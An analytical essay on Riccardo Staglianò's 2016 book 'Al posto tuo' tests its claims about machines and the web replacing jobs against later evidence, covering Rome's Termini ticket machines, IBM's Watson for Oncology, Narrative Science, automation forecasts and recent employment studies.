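# Riccardo Staglianò's "Al posto tuo" (2016): how the web and robots replace human work

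## The book's argument and the ticket machines at Rome's Termini station

Riccardo Staglianò's *Al posto tuo* (2016) is an Italian book of reportage about technological unemployment, the job loss that occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears for them. The title means "In your place", and the subtitle means "How the web and robots are stealing our jobs". Staglianò argues that machines that once replaced manual labour now replace office and professional work, while the web has been destroying middle-class jobs.

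Staglianò, born in Viareggio in 1968, writes for il Venerdì, la Repubblica's weekly magazine. Before that he worked from New York for the monthly Reset and the daily Corriere della Sera, and from 2000 to 2010 he taught new media at a university in Rome, according to the biography that accompanies *That place is gone* (2016), his talk at the Festival della Mente. He came to the subject as an enthusiast. In 1994 he was translating Nicholas Negroponte's Wired column for Reset, and three years later he published a short book, *Circo Internet*. He remembers cheering for last-minute flights on Expedia, discounted books on Amazon and music from Napster. He says he can't date when he began to connect those bargains with the travel agencies and bookshops closing near his home. He still considers himself an enthusiast, and describes the book as a lover's criticism of a technology that could get out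 of control.

Staglianò took about a dozen flights to report the book, roughly 100,000 kilometres by his own loose count. He opens it a few hundred metres from his house, at Termini, Rome's main railway station, rather than in Silicon Valley, the Nevada desert, Texas or New York, because he wants Italians to understand that the foreign reports are about them. A reader in Rome might treat a computer that advises cancer doctors in New York, or software that writes news in Chicago, as somebody else's problem. Staglianò grants that such technologies may take a little time to reach Italy, but warns that the delay keeps shrinking. He writes that the ticket machine in the station hall is already one of them, though among the least intelligent.

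### Twenty-four windows, then sixteen

Termini used to have twenty-four ticket windows. When Staglianò counted, on a Sunday morning in late summer, sixteen were left, and a dozen self-service machines stood where the other eight had been. More machines filled the main hall and the passages to the platforms. He asked Trenitalia, the state-owned train operator, when the change had happened. The company gave no date and referred only to a path towards "new and disintermediated" ways of selling, but it did tell him there were 104 machines. People were still queuing at the remaining windows that morning, and Roma girls at the machines were offering to help confused tourists in the hope of a tip.

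Staglianò is most interested in how the machines and the clerks compare on output and cost. A machine issues about 500 tickets a day on average and costs "a few tens of thousands of euros", maintenance included. A clerk issues about 200 in a shift and costs at least twice as much every year. Staglianò then asks readers which of the two they would bet on if saving money were the only consideration.

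Staglianò doesn't calculate a cost per ticket, and his figures are too imprecise to calculate one without some guesses. Suppose the machine costs €30,000 in all, lasts five years and runs every day, and the clerk costs €60,000 a year and works 220 shifts.

| | Machine | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over five years | €30,000 | €300,000 |
| Tickets over five years | 500 × 365 × 5 = 912,500 | 200 × 220 × 5 = 220,000 |
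| Cost per ticket | about 3 cents | about €1.36 |

On these assumptions, a clerk's ticket costs about 41 times as much as a machine's. The ratio stays the same if the machine's price doubles, provided the clerk's cost is still twice that price. But it does depend on how one reads Staglianò's sentence. The "tens of thousands" are more naturally read as the machine's total cost, but if they are its annual cost, its tickets cost about 16 cents each and a clerk's ticket costs roughly eight times as much, which would still be enough for an accountant to favour the machine.

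The machine's 500 tickets are a day's sales, while the clerk's 200 are a single shift's, and a day can hold more than one shift. Two clerks taking turns at a window sell 400 tickets a day, and three sell 600, which is more than the machine. If a shift lasts eight hours, the clerk sells 25 tickets an hour, the same rate as a machine in use for twenty hours a day. The machine is therefore no faster than the clerk, but it has the advantage of needing no wages for a second shift or for Sundays.

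The sales figures are also odd. If all 104 machines sold 500 tickets a day, they would sell 52,000 in total, while the old twenty-four windows, on two shifts each, would have sold 9,600. Either the average of 500 comes from somewhere other than Termini, or most of the machines' sales there are business that the windows never handled. The eight closed windows would have sold 3,200 tickets a day, which six or seven machines could cover. The case shows why a railway would prefer machines, but 104 machines do not equate to 104 clerks' jobs, let alone more.

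### What became of the clerks

Staglianò got two answers about the people behind the eight missing windows. Trenitalia told him that staff had come out of their glass booths and offices and now worked in direct contact with customers, the better to understand their needs. An official of the Cgil, a trade union confederation, told him that those people had retired and that the company had not replaced them. (Staglianò adds, to his credit, that the same official's count of the machines was stuck at a quarter of the real number.)

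The two accounts are compatible, since some clerks may have moved and others retired. In both, Trenitalia dismisses no one and reduces staff by attrition, where an employer does not refill a post when its holder leaves. Whoever would have got the job next loses out and never learns of it. Staglianò, however, expected dismissals. He wrote that, if it had not happened already, Trenitalia would soon notice that it no longer needed all these men and women to sell tickets, and would start to dismiss the surplus.

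Ten years later there is little sign of that. The clearest record covers Lazio, the region around Rome, where Trenitalia runs regional trains under a contract for 2018 to 2032 whose financial plan calls for steadily lower costs in direct sales. Regione Lazio's *Piano di intervento vendita ed informazioni* for 2018–2020 lists 21 staffed ticket offices and 123 machines. The offices at Bracciano, Anagni and Zagarolo were due to close by the end of 2018, and those at Tivoli, Bagni di Tivoli and Aprilia a year later. Each of these stations was to have a machine that takes cash and cards. Tivoli's office was still among the 16 in the region's *Allegato 2 Servizi Connessi* for January 2025, at least five years after it was due to close. By June 2026 it had gone, and Regione Lazio's updated *Allegato 2 Servizi Connessi* (2026) lists 15 offices and 159 machines.

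The number of machines had not changed since January 2025 either. By then passengers were switching to their phones. In its plan for 2025–2027, also titled *Piano di intervento vendita ed informazioni*, the region reports that the share of sales made through the whole physical network, including machines, has fallen steadily since 2018 while digital sales have grown. Staglianò mentions in passing that he had the railway's app on his phone in 2015, and the app has turned out to matter more than the kiosks. Passengers' access to tickets did not obviously suffer. Of Lazio's 91 stations, 55 met the transport regulator's standard for places to buy a ticket in 2018, and 71 did in 2025.

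Those regional lists don't cover Termini's own ticket office. According to Trasporti-Italia's *Stazione Roma Termini*, Trenitalia has replaced the traditional ticket office there with a service area where staff sell quick tickets from tablets, reopen bookings and help people recover lost property. The trade site calls them consultants rather than simple ticket clerks. In May 2025 Trenitalia added staffed assistance desks in the station, which are designed to allow for ticket machines on their outer walls, according to *A Roma Termini arrivano i nuovi FrecciaPoint di Trenitalia* (2025), published by its parent company, Gruppo FS. Trenitalia's answer to Staglianò about direct contact with customers seems to have described a real policy, though it reads like public relations.

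It is unclear how many people the policy covers. Trenitalia (2024) told parliament that it had 24,800 employees, including over 5,800 conductors and over 6,000 drivers, but gave no figure for ticket-office and assistance staff. In September 2025, the transport union Uiltrasporti was asking the company for staffing figures, according to its bulletin *Trenitalia* (2025). Two months later, in *Incontro con Trenitalia* (2025), the unions complained that employees had to sell tickets and assist passengers within a single shift, sometimes in places far apart, and took this as proof of a structural staff shortage. Trenitalia was planning to bring in agency workers for the summer and the Winter Olympics.

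Unions have an interest in saying that there are too few workers, but this dispute would be surprising at a company that was shedding surplus clerks. Trenitalia has also kept hiring, although for other jobs. In September 2025 its Sicilian division took on 36 conductors and four people for "assistance and sales", according to Gruppo FS's *Trenitalia Sicilia* (2025). Most likely, the Cgil official and the company were both right, and Trenitalia cut ticket-selling jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled and moved the remaining sales work into a different job.

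### Robots out of their cages

Selling a ticket is routine work, which follows fixed rules and is therefore easy to automate. The factory jobs that industrial robots took over were also routine, but the book identifies a more recent change in factories. Gosetti (2018), in *Guardare “dentro” il lavoro*, a journal note on Staglianò's work, quotes a passage (pp. 87–88) that describes collaborative robots as the real revolution. Older robots moved car bodies and other heavy parts and could injure anyone who came close, so factories kept them behind plexiglass. The new ones are less dangerous, so they have come out from behind it. Gosetti adds that such a robot stops at a light touch of the hand and can learn to recognise an approaching person.

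The cage had also divided the work, with humans doing everything outside it. A robot that can stand at the same bench as a person can in principle take over part of what that person does there. Gosetti, however, mainly sees a closer interaction between worker and machine, and the quoted passage alone does not establish whether a firm that buys such a robot will need fewer people.

In slides for a talk that shares the book's title, Staglianò cites 60,000 "Licenziamenti" (dismissals) at a single factory of Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles electronics for Apple and others. He credits the figure to the South China Morning Post of May 2016. The book had come out months earlier, so the claim appears only in his talks.

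The claim that Foxconn replaced 60,000 workers with robots doesn't hold up as stated. The figure came from Xu Yulian, a local official in Kunshan, who told a newspaper that one factory had gone from 110,000 employees to 50,000 "thanks to the introduction of robots", as the BBC reported in *Foxconn replaces '60,000 factory workers with robots'*. Foxconn confirmed to the BBC that it was automating many tasks but denied that this meant long-term job losses. The technology site Motherboard noticed that the newspaper's article never mentioned layoffs, and asked Dan Panzica, an industry analyst and former Foxconn vice president, about the number. Panzica doubted it. He said that many of the operators were temporary workers of 17 or 18 who went back to school after a semester, and that Foxconn moved people between its sites all the time. When the company introduced robots, it typically merged a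 few routine jobs into one partly mechanised workstation, which a person still loaded and unloaded.

As a former executive, Panzica is not a neutral source, and he understated Foxconn's ambitions. Morris (2016), writing in Fortune that December, described a three-step plan by which the company hoped eventually to automate some of its production fully. It is therefore plausible that the number of workers at Kunshan fell sharply, partly because of robots. But nobody has shown that 60,000 workers were dismissed, and Staglianò treats a smaller workforce as proof of a mass dismissal. He makes a similar leap when he predicts dismissals at Termini because eight windows are closed.

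### When machines take the next job too

Staglianò expects readers to object that machines have been replacing workers since the first industrial revolution. He agrees that in the past, a labourer who lost work in the fields to a better plough eventually found a job in a factory, which the extra wealth from ploughs had helped to create. But he argues that this no longer works. After replacing blue-collar workers, machines are now replacing white-collar workers, who do cognitive work, meaning work done mainly with the mind, from answering calls to diagnosing illness. Someone who loses a manufacturing job and looks for one in services may find that an algorithm already answers the phones. He thinks that doctors, lawyers, journalists, financial analysts and professors are exposed as well.

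In the old mechanism, a machine lets fewer people make the same amount. Prices fall or profits rise, so someone has more to spend. The spending creates demand for other things, and making those things requires labour. Staglianò disputes only this last step. He argues that the new demand may still come, but a machine will meet it. His argument doesn't require machines that can do everything, only machines that learn new tasks faster than displaced people find them. The Festival della Mente's summary of *That place is gone* describes his position in the same terms, with machines destroying more jobs than they create.

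Staglianò writes that work is the source of a person's identity as well as their income. He cites the scholar Cristobal Young's finding that losing work does more social harm than divorce.

The Termini clerks offer a small test of the book's thesis because they moved from selling tickets to assisting passengers, which meant rebooking stranded travellers, arranging replacement buses and explaining what had gone wrong. That work is less routine, but automation is reaching it too, about ten years after it reached ticket sales. In September 2025 Trenitalia told Uiltrasporti about a tool that would gather information on a given train from several systems so that an employee could answer a customer. By July 2026 it was studying or starting trials of a system called AI Station Support and of remote digital customer care, according to Uiltrasporti's *Incontro con Trenitalia Commerciale* (2026). Regione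 Lazio also expects AI techniques to help passengers directly by offering personalised alternatives when a train is late or a connection fails. For now, the station tools support employees rather than replace them, and at the July meeting the unions were asking for more staff to handle a large number of complaints.

For evidence about the whole economy, which one workplace can't provide, the book relies on the Great Decoupling, the claim that from about 2000 productivity kept rising while employment stopped rising with it. Gosetti quotes the passage (p. 69) and finds the pattern serious, but doesn't side with either those who once again predict the end of work or those who expect things to go as they did before. He thinks that which jobs disappear depends on how firms organise work around a technology and on who has the power to decide. The ticket office closures in Lazio fit this view rather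 well, since the machines made them possible but a contract between the region and the railway determined when they happened.

### The objection from history

After *Al posto tuo* came out, audiences kept raising the historical objection, which Staglianò (2018) returned to in *Lavoretti*. People told him that technology had been taking jobs since the first industrial revolution, yet everyone was still eating, drinking and enjoying themselves. They also asked how he could speak of theft when the United States was at full employment. This second objection is arguably harder to answer, because technological unemployment should show up as unemployment. It is less of a problem for the claim that displaced workers end up in worse jobs, which are the subject of *Lavoretti*.

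Staglianò has two replies to the argument from history. The first is that the technology is new in kind. Machine learning, which lets software learn from data without a programmer writing every rule, is now combined with big data, the unprecedented mass of information that people's digital activity produces. His example is Google Translate, which he says went from ridiculous to surprisingly accurate after processing billions of pages by the European Union's official translators.

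This is a good answer to one version of the objection. Older automation stopped where nobody could write down the rules, and that limit protected most cognitive work. A translator can't list the rules for a good translation, but translators have produced enough good translations to train software that could replace them. The ticket machine at Termini, however, needs no machine learning. It is the older kind of automation applied to a clerk's job, so the book's opening scene illustrates the spread of machines into service work but doesn't support the claim that something new is driving it. And the fact that machines can do a wider range of tasks is not enough to predict how quickly new work will appear for people.

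His other reply is about the history itself. Citing the economic historian Gregory Clark of the University of California, Davis, he writes that wages fell after 1770 and took sixty or seventy years to start growing again. People who cite steam looms as a comfort overlook the two generations of workers who lived through those decades.

Economic historians have disagreed about those wages for decades. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson, in *English Workers' Living Standards During the Industrial Revolution* (1983), found that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) found a much smaller improvement, of less than 15 per cent in the average working-class family's standard of living between the 1780s and the 1850s. Clark's later series, in *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (2005), shows faster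 growth than Feinstein's. Robert Allen sided with Feinstein, and in *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 per cent.

Staglianò's figure of sixty or seventy years has respectable support if he means that wages barely moved while output grew. His statement that wages fell is weaker, since even Feinstein's pessimistic figures show a small gain over the whole period. The British episode also doesn't match his thesis well, because it concerns the pay of people who mostly had work. It is evidence that a transition can go badly for a lifetime or more, which is reason enough for a politician to worry. But it ended with rising wages and new jobs that machines had not taken, and Staglianò argues that this time those jobs won't be there.

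## Software that diagnoses and writes: Watson and Narrative Science

The ticket machine at Termini does routine work, but Staglianò claims that machines now do cognitive work as well, and his prologue gives two cleverer systems as examples. One is IBM's Watson, which he calls a robot oncologist and places at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The other is the software journalist of Narrative Science, a Chicago company whose programs wrote news from data. Staglianò expected both to reach Italian hospitals and newsrooms before long.

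Staglianò was describing real products, which hospitals and publishers were already paying for when the book came out. But both systems needed much more help from people than his nicknames for them suggest.

### How Watson advised cancer doctors

Watson for Oncology, the product that hospitals bought, suggested treatments for patients who already had a diagnosis. STAT, a medical news site, investigated it in 2017, and Scientific American reprinted the report as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

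The process began at Sloan Kettering, where doctors told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer with three oncologists and five IBM engineers. For each kind of patient, the oncologists had to choose which treatment Watson should show in green (recommended), which in orange (an alternative) and which in red (not recommended). They had very little evidence for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but had to choose anyway. In later sessions they would feed in the hospital's real cases to reinforce the training.

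Staff at the hospitals that bought the system had to enter each patient's details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week on this before clicking a button labelled "Ask Watson". The system returned its coloured list with some journal articles attached, and the oncologists decided on the treatment. In one case that STAT describes, Watson recommended a chemotherapy that the doctors had already chosen for a 73-year-old with lung cancer.

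Watson's cancer recommendations came from its training by a couple of dozen doctors at one hospital, Sloan Kettering, and were not based on which patients had lived longer. It searched the medical literature only for studies to support those recommendations, though an IBM salesperson told customers that it could identify new approaches to cancer. Because doctors had to supply Watson's preferences, it is an awkward example for Staglianò, who answers the objection from history by arguing that machine learning frees software from rules that people supply.

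They also had to keep them up to date. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, said that guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed worldwide within a week of a conference presentation, and that Watson couldn't be updated that fast. At MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, Lynda Chin led a separate Watson project and found that the acronyms, errors and shorthand in medical records were much harder for a machine to read than expected. The hospital spent $60 million before shelving the project. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson sometimes recommended a drug he would not normally give to that patient, backed by a study of a different kind of patient, and could not explain why.

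Watson's economics also differ from those of the ticket machine. IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient for its Watson products, and hospitals paid this on top of the oncologist's salary because they still needed the oncologist. Watson came closest to replacing oncologists at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, where doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100 per cent of the time. No oncologist lost a job there, and patients probably got better care than before.

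### Whether the advice was any good

Researchers mostly tested Watson by measuring how often it agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea that compared Watson with a hospital's multidisciplinary team, the specialists who decide a patient's treatment together. Watson agreed with the team in 81.5 per cent of 1,807 cases if both its "recommended" and "for consideration" treatments count as matches, and in 52.7 per cent of 2,463 cases if only "recommended" ones do. The lower figure seems the fairer measure of a supposed robot oncologist, since a system that offers several acceptable options leaves the choice to someone else. In almost one in ten cases from the seven studies with full data, the team chose a treatment that Watson had marked as not recommended.

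Results varied widely around the average. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 Watson studies in which agreement ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 per cent. Agreement was generally lower for advanced cancers, for older patients and where hospitals had limited access to the recommended drugs. Much simpler programs, which follow published guidelines like a flowchart, often did better. EasyOncology matched a German team's decisions on prostate cancer in 99 per cent of cases, although the comparison with Watson is loose because the patients and cancers differed.

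High agreement shows that the software can reproduce what doctors already do, but not that patients live longer. Low agreement mattered commercially, though. A Danish hospital found that its doctors agreed with Watson only about 33 per cent of the time and dropped the project.

In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM slides that mentioned "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) describes the best-known example, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson suggested a treatment that carries an official warning against its use in patients with serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering said it believed such cases came from testing, and that nobody had given the advice to a real patient. STAT knew of no deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson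 recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, which also quotes a Florida doctor telling IBM, "We can't use it for most cases." If Sloan Kettering is right, the bleeding patient is weak evidence of danger, though the doctor's complaint, which came from a paying customer, is harder to dismiss.

IBM sold much of its health business to the private equity firm Francisco Partners in January 2022. The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and IBM kept the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The unit had annual revenues of about $1 billion and was reportedly losing money (SiliconANGLE, 2022, *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners*). In its announcement, IBM (2022) named several of the products it was selling, and Watson for Oncology was not among them.

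There is little evidence that Italian hospitals used Watson in the way Staglianò expected. None of the 26 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed came from Italy. The one Italian study they mention tested another program, OncoCure, which agreed with the doctors on 85.2 per cent of 61 breast cancer cases. An Italian hospital could have used Watson without publishing anything, but widespread use would probably have left some trace in the research.

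### How Narrative Science wrote the news

Narrative Science grew out of StatsMonkey, a Northwestern University project that wrote reports of baseball games. Baseball suited it because every play leaves numbers behind. Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016), which appeared in the same month as Staglianò's book, explains how such software worked:

1. It collected the data, such as the score, each play and the players' past records.
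2. It used statistics to find unusual or decisive events.
3. It ranked those events by importance.
4. It arranged them into a story by following rules that people had written in advance.
5. It passed the text to the publisher's system, which could put it online with no editor involved.

People did most of their work before the first story came out. Engineers had to tell the software that the team with the most runs wins, even if the other team has more hits. Journalists defined what counted as newsworthy. Linguists turned the logic of sample articles into rules for building sentences, and journalists wrote the phrases themselves where no samples existed. So this was mostly the older kind of automation, like the ticket machine.

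Within those limits, the software was very productive. Forbes used Narrative Science's program from 2012 to preview company earnings, and a year later the investigative newsroom ProPublica used it to describe more than 52,000 schools. No editor would have paid reporters to write that many school profiles. The Associated Press, which used a rival company's software for earnings reports, published more than ten times as many as before, and one of its managers said the error rate had fallen from about seven per cent to one. Much of this output, like many of the tickets from Termini's machines, was extra and replaced no one's work.

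The software could only write from facts that someone had already put into a database. It could not interview a source or work out why something had happened. Kristian Hammond, a partner in the company, told Nieman Reports that the aim was to augment existing coverage rather than replace it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but given the software's limits, he was probably right. The exceptions were sports recaps and earnings reports. Tow Center's *For Journalists* records a consensus among reporters that they could not compete with software on speed or scale in those areas.

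Narrative Science, the company behind Staglianò's software journalist, later moved away from newsrooms. Reiter (2021), a specialist in text-writing software, recalls in the blog post *Tableau buys Narrative Science* that the company started with journalism and sport and drifted towards financial reporting and business intelligence, the analysis of a company's own data. From late 2019 its main product was Lexio, which, according to TechTarget, wrote narratives from a customer's internal figures. The software firm Salesforce then bought Narrative Science for its Tableau division. The company had about 75 employees at the time, according to GeekWire's *Data storytelling company Narrative Science will join Tableau via Salesforce acquisition*. Its technology became a feature that explains charts in plain language.

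### A prescription in Utah and a newspaper in Italy

The two products failed to do what Staglianò expected, but other software has since gone further than either. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues patients' first prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The pilot lasts a year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that two other pilots began alongside it, for repeat prescriptions and for care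 plans in pelvic floor therapy.

Prescribing acne cream is far less serious than treating lung cancer, but the Utah system makes the decision itself, which Watson never did. By the third stage, most patients will get a prescription that no doctor has looked at, through a service that starts at $4.99 a month. Staglianò asks which one to bet on if saving money were the only consideration, and here the answer is the software, which is uncomfortable for doctors. We don't yet know whether these patients would otherwise have paid for an appointment or gone without.

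In journalism, large language models have removed the need for a database. They learn from huge amounts of text and can write fluently about almost anything without templates. In March 2025 the Italian daily Il Foglio began a month-long experiment with a four-page supplement that AI wrote in full, including the headlines. Its journalists typed in questions and read the answers, The Guardian reported. The articles were clear and grammatical, but those on the news pages quoted no one directly, and reporters were still needed to interview people.

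Software that writes news reached an Italian newsroom nine years after the book, from a different supplier. Staglianò was right that the delay between America and Italy was shrinking, at least for software that people use through a browser. Italians could use ChatGPT as soon as Americans could, in November 2022, though a dispute with Italy's privacy regulator cut off access for about a month the next spring. Medicine is slower because a machine that prescribes needs government permission.

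### The forecasts in his talks

In the slides for his talks, Staglianò moves from such cases to the whole economy, citing four figures: 47 per cent, 5 million jobs by 2020, 7 million by 2025 and 15 million. These figures measure different things, though they appear to describe the same trend. Two of them rely on the same method.

The 47 per cent is almost certainly the estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They took official descriptions of 702 American occupations and, with a group of machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 of them by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those 70, using nine traits they thought machines would struggle with, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity. The model gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Occupations that scored above 70 per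 cent accounted for 47 per cent of American jobs. Frey and Osborne thought machines might be able to do these jobs within perhaps a decade or two, but said they were not estimating how many would actually be automated.

Italian accounts rarely included that caveat. Osservatorio CPI, a research group on public finances, reported that some forecasters expected a loss of 47 per cent of jobs. The blog of Beppe Grillo, the comedian who co-founded the Five Star Movement, said that Oxford expected half of today's jobs to disappear in 20 years, and that any reader therefore had a 50 per cent chance of losing theirs, whatever it was. This is wrong for two reasons. A job that a machine could do may survive because the machine costs too much, because the law forbids it or because customers prefer a person. The probabilities also differ hugely between occupations.

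Those differences are also a problem for Staglianò's list of exposed professions. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 0.4 per cent for physicians, about 3 for university teachers, 3.5 for lawyers, 11 for reporters and 23 for financial analysts, and classed them all as low risk. Their model supports his worry about office clerks and call-centre staff, but not about the professional elite. Staglianò's guess about what software would learn to do now looks better than theirs, however, because they counted originality as an obstacle to automation and language models have since become rather good at writing.

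Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn made a different objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, and used a survey of what individual workers did. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, yet only 24 per cent of those clerks could do their work without teamwork or face-to-face contact. This method reduced the estimated share of American jobs at high risk from 47 per cent to 9 per cent. Both figures estimate only what machines could do, and the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on whether one assumes that machines replace whole occupations or particular tasks.

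Andy Haldane's figure of 15 million jobs belongs in the same category. Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, gave it in a 2015 speech, *Labour's Share*, after the Bank had repeated Frey and Osborne's exercise for Britain. The Bank multiplied the number of people in each occupation by the probability of automation and added up the results. The total was nearly half of British employment, close to Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent for the United States, but it adds no independent evidence because it relies on the same method.

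Only the World Economic Forum forecast actual losses. For *The Future of Jobs* (2016), it surveyed personnel chiefs at large companies and projected that 15 economies would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million between 2015 and 2020, a net loss of about 5.1 million. Two thirds of the losses would be in office and administrative work, which fits Staglianò's thesis. But the net loss was less than 0.3 per cent of those economies' roughly 1.86 billion workers, and the forecast covered every cause of change, not just machines.

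The pandemic made it impossible to check the forecast cleanly in 2020. The International Labour Organization put that year's fall in global employment at 114 million, more than twenty times the forum's figure, for reasons unrelated to robots. The forum's later forecasts also inspire little confidence in its method, and they switch too easily between net losses and net gains to support much of an argument either way. In 2024 Orecchio, in *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro, studiare ci salverà*, cited its forecast of 14 million jobs lost in five years. Alfieri (2025) reported a new forecast of 170 million jobs created and 92 million lost, a net gain of 78 million.

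The remaining number, 7 million jobs by 2025, comes from the consultancy McKinsey, and its date has also passed. The slide doesn't specify the country or whether the number allows for new jobs, so there is nothing to compare it with.

### Hiring in the exposed jobs

Records of who has a job give better evidence. Economists sort occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, then track employment in each group.

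In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their earlier *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used records from ADP, a large payroll company. After allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, it reported a relative decline of 13 per cent for young workers, while employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

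The Banque de France reported a similar pattern in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Canada's national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring there had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a generally weak job market for young people explains at least part of the fall.

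These findings partly support Staglianò. The American and French results concern jobs that AI can affect, many of them white-collar, and the people losing out are those trying to enter these jobs. The number of clerks at Termini probably fell in the same way. But experienced professionals have mostly kept their jobs, and none of the three studies shows machines replacing white-collar workers on the scale his slides imply.

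The evidence for Italy is thinner. Randstad (2025), the research foundation of a staffing company, scored Italian occupations separately for automation risk, exposure to AI and compatibility with machine learning. The people at highest risk of automation were mostly men aged 15 to 24, often foreign and with little education, in sectors with a lot of manual work. They are nearly the opposite of Staglianò's white-collar professionals. Like Frey and Osborne, the foundation measured what machines could take over, not whether Italian firms have cut back on hiring young office workers.

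## Instagram's thirteen employees and the cost of free services

The web can close a travel agency without doing any of the agent's tasks, whereas Watson and the acne prescriber in Utah do part of a doctor's work. Staglianò expects readers to ask why his subtitle blames the web as well as robots, which he says are easy to dislike. He answers that the bargains he used to cheer for had consequences for the industries that once charged full price. Record shops became curiosities, newspapers suddenly struggled to balance their books, and universities could expect harder times. According to the Festival della Mente summary of his talk, the web and robots are now following globalisation and finance in "killing the middle class".

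### One winner and very few staff

The first of two mechanisms Staglianò describes is the winner-takes-all market, in which one firm gets nearly all the customers and the rest share what is left. His example is Google, which handles over 90 per cent of searches. He thinks the same happens in a great many online industries and has made economic inequality much worse.

Such markets arise because an extra search costs Google almost nothing, so the firm with the best results can serve everyone. More searches also give it more data on which results people click, and more users attract more advertisers. A bookshop can serve only the people who live near it, so there was room for thousands.

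The Google figure was about right. In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google handled roughly nine in ten general searches in the United States and had broken the law to protect its monopoly. Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 alone to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Its dominance is therefore partly due to contracts that a court can forbid, which fits Staglianò's view that the web's effects, unlike earthquakes, are open to political control.

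Google's dominance doesn't by itself destroy many jobs. If five search engines shared the market equally, they would probably employ somewhat more engineers, but not enough to matter to the middle class. The losses occur in other businesses, such as newspapers whose advertisers moved to Google.

The second mechanism, economies of scale, affects jobs more directly. The cost of serving each user falls as the number of users grows, so a few people can do what once took thousands. Staglianò mentions one teacher with 100,000 students, and the photo-sharing app Instagram, with 300 million users and thirteen employees. He says the jobs destroyed this way were essentially middle-class.

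The class was probably modelled on the free course in artificial intelligence that Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig ran from Stanford in 2011. About 160,000 people enrolled, a number that appears on its own in Staglianò's slides, but only about 23,000 finished. One lecturer can reach more students than a stadium holds, but most of them seem to need something else from a university as well.

### Who pays for free things

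*Guardare “dentro” il lavoro* quotes a passage from page 59 in which Staglianò calls free goods one of the internet's most subversive ideas. Things people had always paid for suddenly cost nothing, or appeared to. He explains this appearance more fully in a later essay, *Piattaforme di lavoro (e di lotta)* (Staglianò, 2024), where he writes that Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube make money by selling advertising on their users' social lives. The users supply the content, working unpaid in exchange for time spent in company.

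Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, told Staglianò that people like free music but protest when a friend in an orchestra runs out of money. They also love low prices online, he said, but lament each shop that closes, and they read the news for free but miss the days when newspapers were healthy. Staglianò calls this a kind of schizophrenia between what people save as consumers and the harm they suffer as citizens.

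The loss of bookshops to cheaper sellers is a collective-action problem. No single purchase closes a bookshop, so each customer is better off taking the discount, whatever everyone else does. Telling people to feel guilty about their shopping is therefore unlikely to help much. Lanier's argument also leaves out what happens to the savings. Someone who saves €10 on books can spend it in a restaurant, which employs people too. To show a net loss of jobs, Staglianò has to rely on his claim that machines will also meet the new demand.

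Newspapers are probably his best case. The Pew Research Center counted about 71,000 newsroom jobs at American newspapers in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. Over the same period, newsrooms that publish only online grew from about 7,400 jobs to 18,000. So online publishers replaced roughly a quarter of the 40,000 jobs that newspapers lost.

### Thirteen people and 300 million users

Staglianò's figures for Instagram's employees and users, which work out to 23 million users per employee, come from different years. Instagram had thirteen employees and about 30 million users in April 2012, when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion. It reached 300 million users in December 2014, when it was part of Facebook, which had over 9,000 employees.

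| | Users | Employees | Users per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram as the book describes it | 300 million | 13 | 23 million |
| Instagram at its sale, April 2012 | about 30 million | 13 | 2.3 million |
| Facebook as a whole, end of 2014 | 1.39 billion | 9,199 | about 151,000 |

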